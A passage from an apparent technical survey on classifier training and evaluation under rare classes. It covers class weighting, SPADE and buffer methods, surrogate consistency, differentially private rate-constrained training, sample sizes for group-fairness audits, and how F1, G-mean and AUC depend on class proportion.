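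The fixed weights still leave a lot of noise, since one example in 100 produces a step about 99 times as large as the others. For convex losses, a standard bound on the excess loss after T single-example steps is of order D·G/√T, where D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones and G² is the average squared length of the gradient. If unweighted gradients have length 1, the weights raise G² to 0.01·50² + 0.99·0.505², or about 25, so reaching the same bound takes about 25 times as many steps. Measuring balanced accuracy also takes more test examples than measuring accuracy, by the same factor of 1/(4π(1 − π)).

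Drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives for every batch removes this factor, because no example then needs a large weight. This requires a stored data set sorted by class, so it doesn't work on a stream that can be read only once. It speeds up only the optimisation, because it adds no new positives to the data.

### Measures whose weights change during training

Narasimhan and colleagues study measures that are concave functions of the true positive rate, P, and the true negative rate, N = 1 − FPR. Their examples are the smaller of the two rates, min(P, N); the G-mean, √(PN); the H-mean, 2PN/(P + N); and the Q-mean, 1 − √(((1 − P)² + (1 − N)²)/2). Compared with balanced accuracy, all four more heavily penalise a classifier that does well on one class and badly on the other.

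By the chain rule, the gradient of such a measure is a weighted sum of the gradients of P and N. For the G-mean, the weights are ½·√(N/P) and ½·√(P/N). When P = 0.4 and N = 0.9, the weights are 0.75 and 0.33, and if P rises to 0.8, they become 0.53 and 0.47. A single example can provide an unbiased estimate of the gradient of P or N, but it isn't enough to determine the current weights, which depend on the classifier's performance over the whole distribution.

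Estimating the rates from each batch doesn't solve this. Take a classifier with P = N = 0.8 and a batch with one positive. The sample value of P is 0 with probability 0.2, which makes min(P, N) equal to 0. Otherwise it is 1, and the minimum equals the sample value of N, which averages 0.8. The expected minimum on such batches is therefore 0.64, although the population value is 0.8, and averaging over more of these batches doesn't reduce the gap.

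One response is to use batches large enough to make the bias small. *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions* does this with a memory buffer. Its single-pass method, 1PMB, fills the buffer with s examples, calculates the gradient of a surrogate for the measure on all of them, takes one step and empties the buffer. It returns the average of the parameters from all steps.

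A larger buffer s gives a more accurate estimate of the surrogate but allows fewer steps. The surrogate's value on s examples differs from its value on the full data by order 1/√s. T examples allow only T/s steps, and stopping after that many leaves an error of order √(s/T). These errors balance when s is √T, giving a total error of order T^(−1/4). With a million examples, this means a buffer of 1,000 and 1,000 steps. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.032, compared with 0.001 at the usual rate of T^(−1/2). Halving the error takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many at the usual rate.

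These rates leave out the class proportion. The experiments used buffers of 500, and in one data set, the KDD Cup 2008 breast cancer detection task, only 0.61% of the 102,294 examples are positive. A random buffer then holds three positives on average, and about 5% of buffers hold none. A two-pass method, 2PMB, addresses this by storing positives on the first pass. On the second pass it reads only negatives, s at a time, and calculates each gradient from the new negatives and the stored positives. The training portion of the cancer data had only about 440 positives, so the buffer could hold all of them.

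The paper compared these methods with cutting-plane methods, which repeatedly process the whole training set, on ranking measures and the F-measure. On the cancer data, 1PMB reached a partial AUC (the AUC restricted to low false positive rates) of 68.2% in 0.10 seconds and 2PMB reached 69.6% in 0.15 seconds, while the cutting-plane method reached 62.5% in 0.39 seconds. For precision among the top-ranked cases, 2PMB did worse than the cutting-plane method (38.7% against 40.8%) but took 0.55 seconds instead of 23. Very large buffers lowered accuracy because they left too few steps.

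### Learning the weights along with the classifier

SPADE, the method of Narasimhan and colleagues for concave measures, doesn't need a buffer. It relies on the fact that a concave surface lies below all its tangent planes and touches each of them. The height of the surface at any point is therefore the lowest height of any tangent plane there:

Ψ(P, N) = min over (α, β) of [α·P + β·N − Ψ*(α, β)].

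Here Ψ is the measure, α and β are the slopes of a plane, and Ψ*, the Fenchel dual of Ψ, sets the plane's height. For min(P, N), the planes are αP + βN, where α and β are non-negative and add up to 1. For the G-mean, the planes have the same form, but with αβ = 1/4. Once α and β are fixed, each plane is a linear rate measure, which an algorithm can optimise one example at a time.

SPADE therefore adjusts the classifier to raise αP + βN − Ψ* and the weights α and β to lower it. It replaces the 0-1 reward for a correct label with a concave reward r for each example, such as one minus the hinge loss. It divides this reward by π for positives, giving r₊, and by 1 − π for negatives, giving r₋. The classifier has parameters w, and the step sizes η and η′ shrink like 1/√t. Each example leads to two updates.

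| Example | Update to the classifier | Update to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | w ← w + η·α·∇r₊(w) | α ← α − η′·r₊(w) |
| Negative | w ← w + η·β·∇r₋(w) | β ← β − η′·r₋(w) |

After each step, SPADE moves w and (α, β) to the nearest permitted values, and at the end it returns the average of all the w's. The update to the weights (α, β) also includes the gradient of Ψ*, which is 0 for min(P, N), the G-mean and the H-mean. For the Q-mean, the gradient is 1 for each weight, and the printed algorithm subtracts it where the proof adds it. With the printed sign, both weights would tend to shrink to 0 and the classifier would stop learning.

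Suppose the measure is min(P, N), with π = 0.01 and rewards of 0 or 1, and the classifier has P = 0.6 and N = 0.9. Over 100 examples, the weight α falls by 60η′ on average and the weight β by 90η′. Restoring their sum to 1 adds 75η′ to each, so overall α rises by 15η′ and β falls by 15η′, which shifts weight towards the positives, where the classifier does worse.

Both updates use gradients that are correct on average, so standard results for online gradient methods apply to each. Narasimhan and colleagues combine these results to prove that after T examples, the value of the measure is within order T^(−1/2) of the best in the class, which is the usual rate for decomposable losses. The guarantee applies to the measure calculated from the surrogate rewards, not from the true rates. It also assumes that the measure has bounded slopes. The G-mean doesn't, because its slope becomes infinite as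 either rate approaches 0. Adding a small bonus of t^(−1/4) to the rewards at step t avoids this problem, but the rate is then only T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which is no better than the rate with a buffer.

The stated rate omits a factor that grows quickly as the rarer class gets rarer. The bound contains a term 2B²/√T, where B is the largest possible size of a weighted reward. If r can reach 1 and π = 0.01, B is 100, so this term alone stays above 0.05 until T reaches 160 billion. These are worst-case figures, and smaller steps for the weights would make the term proportional to 1/π instead of 1/π². But the theorem doesn't show that SPADE is as fast on rare positives as ordinary training is on balanced classes.

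SPADE also takes π as given. Suppose the true value is 0.01 but the algorithm uses 0.008, a 20% error, which is typical of an estimate from 25 positives. With 0-1 rewards, its estimate of the TPR is then 1.25 times the true value, so when it tries to equalise the two rates, it stops at a true TPR of about 0.72 if N is 0.90. The same error would do less harm if the measure were balanced accuracy.

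The experiments covered min(P, N) and the Q-mean on five data sets, using 70% of each for training and averaging results over five random splits. They compared SPADE with SVMPerf, which optimises a convex surrogate for the whole measure by a cutting-plane method, and with a plug-in method, which fits logistic regression and then tunes a threshold. SPADE usually matched or exceeded their scores, and the gain was 2 to 3% on two data sets. It found the best solution up to 60 times faster than any other method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 12 times faster on the cancer data and twice as fast on a protein data set. Logistic regression without weights or a tuned threshold did very poorly.

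These comparisons include the buffer method only for the F-measure, so they don't test whether SPADE's better rate matters for concave measures. They also omit the simpler method of training with fixed class weights and choosing the ratio of the weights on validation data. By the tangent-plane formula, a classifier that maximises the concave measure also maximises αP + βN for some fixed α and β, which suggests that this method should work well. It requires one training run for each ratio tried, whereas SPADE adjusts the weights in a single run.

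### Which target a surrogate is consistent for

Fast optimisation is useful only if the surrogate leads to the right classifier. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent for a target loss if driving its expected value to the minimum over all possible functions also drives the target's expected value to its minimum. Menon and colleagues analysed two methods for balanced accuracy: thresholding an estimate of η at π̂, and minimising a balanced surrogate loss. Both are consistent in this sense.

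The reason why the second method works is visible at a single case x. If the classifier gives it the score f, the expected balanced surrogate loss is proportional to

(η/π)·φ(f) + ((1 − η)/(1 − π))·φ(−f),

where φ is, for example, the hinge, exponential or cross-entropy loss as a function of y·f. The best score is positive if the first weight is larger than the second, which happens exactly when η exceeds π. This is the optimal rule for balanced accuracy.

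*Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is compatible with this, although its abstract says that cost-sensitive methods "are not Bayes consistent". Its theorem covers every loss with unequal costs for the two classes, but the target is explicitly the ordinary 0-1 loss. The optimal threshold for that target is 1/2, and unequal costs move the threshold away from it. With π = 0.01 and balanced weights, for instance, a case with a 10% chance of being positive gets a positive label, which is the right choice for balanced accuracy but incorrect 90% of the time.

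Both theorems are therefore correct, and each is a reason for caution about the other's method. IMMAX, the loss that Cortes, Mao and colleagues propose, is consistent for the 0-1 loss, so it can't be consistent for balanced accuracy when the classes are unequal. They measure accuracy on test sets with the same imbalance as the training sets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, reweighting lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 67.5% and IMMAX raised it to 80.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. These figures are not evidence against reweighting when the goal is high balanced accuracy.

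### Guarantees that depend on the smallest class

In *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) raise a stronger objection to reweighting. They agree that class-weighted cross-entropy is Bayes-consistent for the balanced loss, which is their target, but in their experiments it did worse than unweighted cross-entropy in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and the largest 100 times the size of the smallest, the average of the class error rates was 28.0% with weights and 27.2% without.

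This is probably because consistency describes the limit of infinite data, while a large network can fit a finite training set perfectly. When the training loss is almost 0 on every example, multiplying some of the terms by 50 changes the total very little, so the decision boundary hardly moves.

Logit adjustment changes the scores instead of the weights. For two classes, it adds ln(π/(1 − π)) to every score during training and drops the shift at prediction time. At π = 0.01 the shift is −4.6, so a positive example needs a score of 4.6 to get the loss that a score of 0 would give without the adjustment. This pushes the network toward a larger margin for the rare class. On the CIFAR-10 test above, logit adjustment reduced the average class error to 22.3%.

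Cortes, Mohri and Zhong generalise both approaches and bound the excess balanced loss in terms of the excess surrogate loss, t. The balanced loss here is the sum of the class error rates, which for two classes is twice the balanced error. If p_min is the probability of the rarest class and the set of models contains the surrogate's best function, the bounds for cross-entropy are

√(2t)/p_min with logit adjustment, and √(2t/p_min) with class weights.

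They conclude that class weights have the stronger guarantee when classes are very unequal. But t has a different scale in the two bounds, because only the weighted loss magnifies errors on the rare class. For example, if π = 0.01 and the excess surrogate loss averages 0.0001 per positive and 0 per negative, then t is 0.000001 with logit adjustment and 0.0001 with class weights, and both bounds equal 0.14. If the same excess occurs on the negatives instead, the bound is 1.41 with logit adjustment and 0.14 with class weights. The advantage of class weights therefore depends on which class the remaining errors come from.

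The guarantee for logit adjustment requires models that can produce any score at any point, while the guarantee for class weights also covers models with bounded scores. The paper gives an example with bounded linear models where logit adjustment yields the wrong classifier.

In the experiments, the generalised weighted loss was best in all six tests with an imbalance of 1,000 to 1, and the generalised logit adjustment was best in all six with 100 to 1. The differences between them were often smaller than the variation across the five runs. On the CIFAR-10 test, the error was 21.9% with the weighted loss and 20.7% with the logit adjustment. The theory can't explain why the generalised weighted loss did so well, because ordinary class-weighted cross-entropy has the same guarantee and did poorly. The version that did best also divided the scores by a different margin parameter for each class,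 but the consistency proof sets all these parameters to 1.

### Metrics that are ratios

Mao and colleagues extend guarantees of this kind to any ratio of two expected losses, with the F-measure as a main example. If the best achievable F-measure is v, maximising the F-measure is equivalent to maximising an ordinary expected reward that adds 2 − v for each hit and subtracts v for each false alarm. Because v is unknown, their method, METRO, guesses a value, trains a classifier on a surrogate loss with the corresponding weights, and uses the result to decide whether the guess was too high or too low. Each run halves the interval that could contain v, so about seven runs locate it within 0.01. A simpler version tries every value on a grid, which takes about 100 runs.

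Their result covers a restricted set of classifiers and a finite sample of m examples, unlike consistency theorems. For the logistic loss, the bound on the shortfall shrinks like m^(−1/4), because it takes the square root of a surrogate error of order m^(−1/2). The bound for the hinge loss doesn't take this square root. Both bounds include a further term if no classifier in the set can minimise the surrogate at every point simultaneously. They also divide by the smallest possible denominator of the metric, which for the F-measure can be as low as π.

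Balanced accuracy doesn't need the search because its denominator is constant, as Mao and colleagues note, so one training run with fixed costs is enough. Narasimhan and colleagues replace the search for v with a simpler iteration, STAMP, which sets v to the current classifier's estimated F-measure, trains with the resulting costs, and repeats. Ignoring logarithmic factors, STAMP needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to come within ε of the best value, which is the usual rate.

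### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. If two data sets differ in a single record, the probability of any result may differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε (about 2.7 at ε = 1), plus a small allowance δ. The standard training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise in proportion to C. This works for a decomposable loss because adding or removing one person changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C.

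Reweighting with a fixed π̂ preserves this structure, but clipping can undo the weights. Suppose that every unweighted gradient has length 1 and π = 0.01. The weighted gradients have length 50 for positives and 0.505 for negatives. If C is 1, clipping shortens the positive gradients to 1, and each positive counts about twice as much as each negative instead of 99 times as much. Raising C to 50 preserves the weights but multiplies the noise by 50.

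Rate constraints cause a deeper problem, because one person's data change other people's gradients. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) considers models that must, for example, keep the false negative rate below a limit or give similar shares of positive predictions to different groups. On a batch, each rate is an average over the members of a class or group. If a group has four members in the batch, each has a weight of 1/4, and adding a fifth lowers the weights of the other four to 1/5. This changes the gradients of those four, and clipping the fifth member's own gradient doesn't limit the change.

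Their algorithm, RaCO-DP, first divides the data into separate groups. Each step then has three parts.

1. For each group and each possible label, the algorithm adds up the model's predicted probabilities over the batch and adds random noise to the total. Each person belongs to one group and has probabilities that sum to 1, so removing anyone changes this table of totals by at most 1.
2. The noisy totals for a group add up to an estimate of its size in the batch. With this estimate as the denominator, each person's gradient depends only on that person's own data, and the algorithm can clip it and add noise as usual.
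3. The same table provides estimates of the rates. The algorithm uses them to increase the penalty on constraints that the model currently violates and to reduce it on the others. This costs no extra privacy, because the table is already private.

The second part resembles conditioning on the labels, which also fixes the denominators and so restores a sum of separate terms. A single private count of each group at the start could also fix them. But the rates change as the model learns, so computing the penalties requires new information at every step.

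The noise matters most for small groups. If the noise in each total follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1 and there are two labels, the estimated size of a group has a standard deviation of 2. This is 40% of a group with five members in the batch, but 0.4% of a group with 500. Group size also affects the convergence theorem's bound on the distance from a stationary point, where no small change to the model would improve the penalised objective. For a fixed model size, the bound shrinks like (nε)^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group, so halving the bound requires the smallest group to be 16 times as large. The theorem covers the algorithm without clipping and doesn't guarantee that the stationary point is a good model.

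In practice, privacy often reduced accuracy only modestly. On three standard tabular data sets, logistic regression trained with RaCO-DP was more accurate than earlier private methods at the same level of disparity between groups, and it sometimes nearly matched training without privacy. An image network with 6.4 million parameters, trained on celebrity photographs at ε = 1, reached 90% accuracy with a gap of 10 percentage points between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The model trained without privacy reached 95% accuracy.

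Clipping can also prevent the algorithm from meeting a constraint. Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of 0 on census data and turned off all the privacy noise. The model still failed to meet the requirement when C was below 12.5, although looser limits on the false negative rate allowed smaller values of C.

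## What changes when rates are compared between groups of people?

The precision of a comparison of a classifier's error rates between groups depends on the number of people in the smallest combination of group and label. A sample of 10,000 people may contain only 50 positives from a small minority, so the measured difference between that group's true positive rate and another's is very noisy. Because of this noise, a classifier that meets a fairness limit on its training data often breaks it on new data.

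### Three measures of group fairness

Demographic parity requires a classifier to label the same share of every group positive. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group, and equalised odds requires the same TPR and FPR. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates equalised odds with a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. The share of creditworthy applicants the bank wrongly refuses must be the same for men and women, and so must the share of applicants who would default that it wrongly approves. The bank may still approve more women than men if more women repay.

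Demographic parity requires the share of positive predictions to be the same in every group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) repeats two common objections to it. It rules out even a perfect classifier if positives are more common in one group than in another. It also permits a classifier that is accurate for one group and guesses at random for another, as long as the shares match.

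Each definition sets one or two gaps to zero, and each gap is a difference between two rates. The TPR gap, for example, is

(minority positives labelled positive) / (minority positives) − (majority positives labelled positive) / (majority positives).

Like Youden's J, the difference between two groups' rates is linear in those rates, with coefficients of 1 and −1. Each rate's denominator is the number of people in a group who have a given label or, for demographic parity, the number of people in the group. These counts don't depend on the classifier, so the earlier proof still works if it conditions on everyone's group and label.

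Agarwal and colleagues cover any fairness rule that consists of linear inequalities between such averages. The "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines fits this form. It requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, so for every pair of groups, one rate minus 0.8 times the other must be at least 0. Predictive parity, which compares precision between groups, doesn't fit, because the classifier determines who is in precision's denominator.

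### A minority of 500 in a sample of 10,000

Suppose that a minority makes up 5% of a sample of 10,000 people and that 10% of each group are positive. The minority then has 50 positives and the majority 950. If the TPR is 0.8 in both groups, the standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.8·0.2/50 + 0.8·0.2/950) = 0.058,

which gives a 95% margin of ±0.11. The table compares this with the other two gaps, assuming an FPR of 0.1 in both groups.

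| Gap | Smaller denominator | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | 500 minority members | 0.017 | ±0.034 |
| FPR | 450 minority negatives | 0.015 | ±0.028 |
| TPR | 50 minority positives | 0.058 | ±0.114 |

The 50 minority positives account for 95% of the variance of the TPR gap, and adding more majority members cannot bring the standard error below 0.057. Recruiting 5,000 people from each group would keep the total at 10,000 but give 500 positives in each group and reduce the margin to ±0.05. Random sampling would require about 52,000 people to reach that margin.

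Auditors usually report the absolute value of a gap, which is not linear in the rates and is biased upwards when the true gap is small. In the example, the true TPR gap is 0, but the measured absolute gap averages 0.046 and exceeds 0.05 in about 39% of samples. For equalised odds, reporting the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps adds to this bias.

Exact equality on a sample is also a poor goal. Woodworth and colleagues point out that it almost never implies exact equality in the population and may be impossible to achieve. If one group has two positives and the other has three, the possible TPRs are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. They match only when the classifier finds all the positives in both groups or none of them. Practical rules therefore limit the gap between the groups' rates.

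Woodworth and colleagues also bound the number of examples needed to detect a gap. Let P_min be the probability of the rarest combination of group and label. Their test raises an alarm if the larger of the two sample gaps exceeds ε/2. For a classifier chosen in advance, the test passes it if both its true gaps are 0 and catches it if either is at least ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

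n > 16·ln(32/δ) / (ε²·P_min).

This formula has only one power of P_min, like the tighter of the two bounds for a rare class, but its constants are loose. With P_min = 0.005, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives a sample size of 2.1 million people, about 40 times the 52,000 that the normal approximation gives for estimating the TPR gap to within 0.05.

### One error term for each rate

Agarwal and colleagues turn training under fairness constraints into a series of cost-sensitive problems. Their algorithm attaches a penalty λ to each constraint, raises it while the current classifier violates the constraint, and trains a new classifier with the resulting costs. Suppose the minority's TPR is too low compared with the overall TPR. In the example, minority positives make up 0.5% of the sample and all positives 10%, so labelling a minority positive correctly adds λ/0.005 − λ/0.1 = 190λ to the classifier's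 score, and labelling a majority positive correctly subtracts 10λ. If the classifier labels everyone positive, the additions for the 50 minority positives cancel the subtractions for the 950 majority positives, so these terms reward only a change in the gap between the two TPRs. This is the reweighting identity again, with group-and-label shares in place of class proportions.

The algorithm outputs a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each prediction. For most standard sets of classifiers, its error rate is within order 1/√n of the lowest achievable under the constraints, apart from logarithmic factors. It violates each constraint by at most a sum of terms of order 1/√nⱼ, one for each rate in the constraint, where nⱼ is the number of people in that rate's denominator. For the constraint on the minority's TPR, the two terms are 1/√50 = 0.141 and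 1/√1,000 = 0.032. For the error rate, the 1/√n term is 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

To get this guarantee, users must loosen each limit by a multiple of these terms. For 95% confidence under equalised odds with two groups, the theorem requires a multiple of at least 3.8, which would loosen the limit on the minority's TPR by 0.65. Agarwal and colleagues ignored this requirement in their experiments and used limits between 0.001 and 0.1. On four data sets of about 8,000 to 60,000 people, the method generally matched or beat the alternatives, and most methods greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy.

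### Many overlapping subgroups

Comparing rates between a few large groups can miss serious disparities. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, yet rejects every black woman and every white man. But a rule can't protect every conceivable subgroup, because the people an imperfect classifier gets wrong are also a subgroup.

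The counts shrink quickly as attributes multiply. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 has about 10 people in each and, at a 10% positive rate, about one positive. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by giving small groups less weight. For a group g, they measure

w_g · |FPR in g − FPR overall|,

where w_g is the share of the whole population who are negative members of g. Suppose the classifiers have VC dimension d_H and the groups have VC dimension d_G. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample and population values of this measure differ, for all classifiers and all groups at once, by at most order

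√(((d_H + d_G)·ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n),

up to further logarithmic factors. (The printed theorem has the population value twice, but its companion for demographic parity makes clear that one should be the sample value.)

This bound contains no group probability because the weight w_g already accounts for it. In the example, minority negatives are 4.5% of the population, so a limit of 0.005 on the weighted gap allows the minority's FPR to differ from the overall FPR by up to about 11 percentage points. The analogous rule for the TPR would never flag the minority, because its positives have a weight of 0.005 and two rates can differ by at most 1, so the weighted gap cannot exceed the limit.

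Woodworth and colleagues object to definitions with this property. They argue that when a limit applies to joint probabilities rather than rates within groups, a classifier can satisfy it and still be arbitrarily unfair to a rare group. They prefer a definition that gives people a reason to collect more data on minorities. Kearns and colleagues reply, in effect, that some discounting is unavoidable if the rule must cover very many groups with one sample. Both points are sound, but a classifier that passes the weighted test may still treat a small group badly.

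The weighted bound doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to check small groups, either. Limiting the minority's unweighted FPR gap to 0.05 would require a weighted gap of at most 0.045·0.05, or 0.00225. The number of examples the theorem requires then grows by a factor of 1/0.045², or 494. An inequality that accounts for the small variance of rare groups should reduce this factor to about 1/0.045, or 22.

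Finding a subgroup with a large weighted gap can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, even for simple kinds of subgroup, it is as hard as a learning problem thought to be intractable in the worst case. But ordinary regression worked as a substitute in their experiments on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

### Why constraints fail on new data

Suppose an algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier with a sample gap of at most 0.05. If a larger gap would allow higher accuracy, the algorithm will choose a classifier whose sample gap is almost exactly 0.05. Because of sampling error, the population gap is about as likely to be larger than the sample gap as smaller, so it will exceed 0.05 about half the time.

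Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, for smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters and a single best solution, the probability of violating a constraint approaches one half as the sample grows. More data make the violations smaller but not rarer. If two constraints both limit accuracy and their sampling errors are independent, the classifier satisfies both a quarter of the time.

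Very flexible sets of classifiers can do worse, because the algorithm can pick a classifier whose gap between groups is small in the sample by luck. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which, with probability at least one half, the gap in the population exceeds a value that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

A natural correction is to tighten the limit by a margin. For 95% confidence, the sample gap plus 1.645 standard errors must stay below the limit. In the example of 10,000 people, the margin is 1.645·0.058 = 0.095, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, so even a classifier with a measured gap of 0 would fail. With TPRs of 0.8, such a classifier would need a sample of about 36,500 people to pass.

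Adding the margin directly can make the optimisation problem non-convex. Xue and colleagues avoid this by requiring the constraint to hold under every slight reweighting of the training examples. They choose how far the weights can vary so that the worst reweighting raises the measured gap by about the desired number of standard errors. This makes a separate estimate of the standard error unnecessary, at least for a single constraint.

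One test of the method used Adult, a census data set, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The constraint capped the difference between men's and women's shares of positive predictions at a value between 0.01 and 0.05. Over 100 runs, ordinary constrained training satisfied the constraint on test data about half the time. The corrected versions were designed to satisfy it 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of the time, and they matched those frequencies. Raising the frequency from one half to 95% increased the error rate by about 2%.

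This experiment doesn't test the method on a very small group or on TPRs. For rates within groups, Xue and colleagues put an estimated group share in the denominator and treat it as a constant. If both groups have the same rate r, this overstates the standard error of the gap by a factor of 1/√(1 − r). At r = 0.2 the factor is 1.12, so nominal 95% coverage would become about 97%, a difference too small to detect in 100 runs. At r = 0.8 the factor is 2.24, and the margin would be much wider than necessary.

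### Correcting a classifier after training

Woodworth and colleagues instead split the data in half. They train a classifier on one half under a loose limit on the gaps. They use the other half to choose the final classifier's probability of answering "positive" for each of the four combinations of group and predicted label. Because this correction involves only four numbers, the bound on the final gaps doesn't depend on how rich the original set of classifiers was.

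The limit during training matters even though a correction follows. Suppose half of all people are positive, group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and another feature matches it 90% of the time, independently of group among people with the same label. Without the limit, training would select the most accurate classifier, which uses only group membership. The best the correction could then do is ignore the classifier's output, which gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier using only the other feature would have satisfied equalised odds with an error rate of 10%. Woodworth and colleagues note that the training step is computationally intractable for almost any interesting set of classifiers.

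*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) starts from a trained classifier and chooses a separate score threshold for each group. It sorts the scores of the positives in each group and uses the ranks to bound the probability that a pair of thresholds breaks the limit. It then chooses the pair with the lowest estimated error rate among those for which this probability is at most δ. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, but no pair qualifies unless each relevant count reaches a minimum.

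The table gives these minimum counts for δ = 0.05 and, in brackets, the total sample size needed to reach each count on average in the running example.

| Requirement | Relevant counts | Gap of at most 0.10 | Gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | members of each group | 36 (720) | 72 (1,440) |
| Equal FPR | negatives in each group | 36 (800) | 72 (1,600) |
| Equal opportunity | positives in each group | 36 (7,200) | 72 (14,400) |
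| Equalised odds | positives and negatives in each group | 42 (8,400) | 86 (17,200) |

For equal opportunity, the minimum number of positives in each group is ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the limit on the gap. This figure comes from setting each group's threshold at the highest score among its n positives. The chance that a group's true TPR exceeds ε is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. When this is at most δ/2 in both groups, both TPRs, and therefore the gap between them, are at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Meeting the minimum therefore guarantees that some thresholds satisfy the limit, but they may not be useful, since a classifier with the thresholds described here finds almost none of the positives.

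Choosing the most accurate pair also requires a smaller δ, because the guarantee must then hold for all candidates at once. With 50 candidate pairs, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.001. For equal opportunity with a limit of 0.10, this raises the minimum from 36 to 73 positives per group, which is more than the 50 positives in the example.

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, a method that also sets thresholds by group but whose guarantee holds only for infinite data. On 1,000 artificial examples with a limit of 0.08 on the TPR gap, the average absolute gap was 0.117 for FairBayes and 0.028 for FaiREE. In the worst 5% of runs, the gap exceeded 0.265 for FairBayes and 0.073 for FaiREE. FaiREE was less accurate (62.1% against 66.3%), but the two were equally accurate when the limit was 0.12.

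On the Adult dataset, with a limit of 0.07, FaiREE reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.034, and accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.5%. Equalised odds was harder to achieve. Under that constraint, FaiREE's accuracy was 84.5% with a limit of 0.10 but 51.2% with a limit of 0.07, which shows that a slightly tighter limit can rule out the useful thresholds.

### Models that change after an audit

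Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to models that developers keep updating. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an auditor who has cases labelled by the current model and a set of possible replacements. The auditor must estimate the demographic parity gap and find a replacement with nearly the same gap. If the smaller group makes up a share p of the sample, the number of cases required is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

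D / (p(1 − p)·ε²),

where D is the "SP dimension", a measure of the richness of the set of replacements that is never larger than its VC dimension. In terms of the smaller group's own count, np, this is about D/ε². The discussion after the theorem leaves out the factor p(1 − p), but the requirement can't be independent of p, because only members of the smaller group provide information about its rate. In their experiments with 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 0.023 on criminal records and 0.008 on student data. Both errors were larger than the tolerance of 0.005 that they had set.

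Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, study how far the gap on the training data can be from the population gap. Their bound depends on κ, a limit on how much information the model contains about the groups and features of the people in the sample. If developers update a model repeatedly on the same data, the amounts for the separate updates add up. Keeping the expected error in the demographic parity gap below ε takes

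n ≥ (κ + ln 2) / (2ε²·p²(1 − p)²).

Zamani and colleagues' bound has one more factor of 1/(p(1 − p)) than Ajarra and Basu's. The extra factor is 21 for a minority of 5% and 101 for a minority of 1%. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, because Ajarra and Basu's holds with high probability for all the replacements, while Zamani and colleagues' limits an average error for one trained model and assumes that the group shares are known.

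Zamani and colleagues correctly write that the dependence on group size is "not an artifact of information theory", but the second power of p comes entirely from their proof technique. Their proof gives each member of a group a weight of 1/p and then uses only the range of the weighted terms, as the proof of the looser bound for the TPR does.

Conditioning on each person's group and dividing by the observed group sizes removes the extra factor. The same information inequality then gives an error of about √((κ + ln 2)/(2np)) for the smaller group, and the same expression with 1 − p in place of p for the larger one. For a team choosing among 1,000 classifiers, κ is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9. With p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the published bound requires 674,000 people and the conditional version about 46,000, which is 15 times fewer. For the TPR gap in the running example, where minority positives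 are 0.5% of the sample, the same change would reduce the requirement by a factor of 147.

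## Why are the F-measure, the G-mean and AUC harder to analyse?

The F-measure is harder to analyse than a linear rate measure because its denominator includes the number of cases that the classifier labels positive, so the denominator varies with the classifier even when the labels are fixed. The G-mean depends only on the true and false positive rates, but it changes very steeply when the TPR or the true negative rate is close to 0. AUC is an average over pairs of examples, and pairs that share an example aren't independent. These difficulties complicate the proofs more than they increase the sampling error. When positives are rare, the sampling error of all three measures is of order 1/√(nπ), the same as for the TPR.

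### Precision and F₁ change with the class proportion

Precision is the share of predicted positives that are truly positive, TP/(TP + FP), which was 28/100 for Finley. The F-measure combines precision with the TPR, or recall. Its usual version, F₁, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F₁ = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

In terms of the population rates,

F₁ = 2π·TPR / (π + π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

so F₁ depends on the class proportion π even when both rates stay the same. The table compares Finley's record with a hypothetical one that has the same rates but a tornado on half of all occasions. AUC equals balanced accuracy here because the forecasts are only "yes" or "no".

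| Measure | Finley's record (π = 1.8%) | Same rates, π = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, AUC | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| G-mean | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Precision | 0.280 | 0.955 |
| F₁ | 0.371 | 0.697 |

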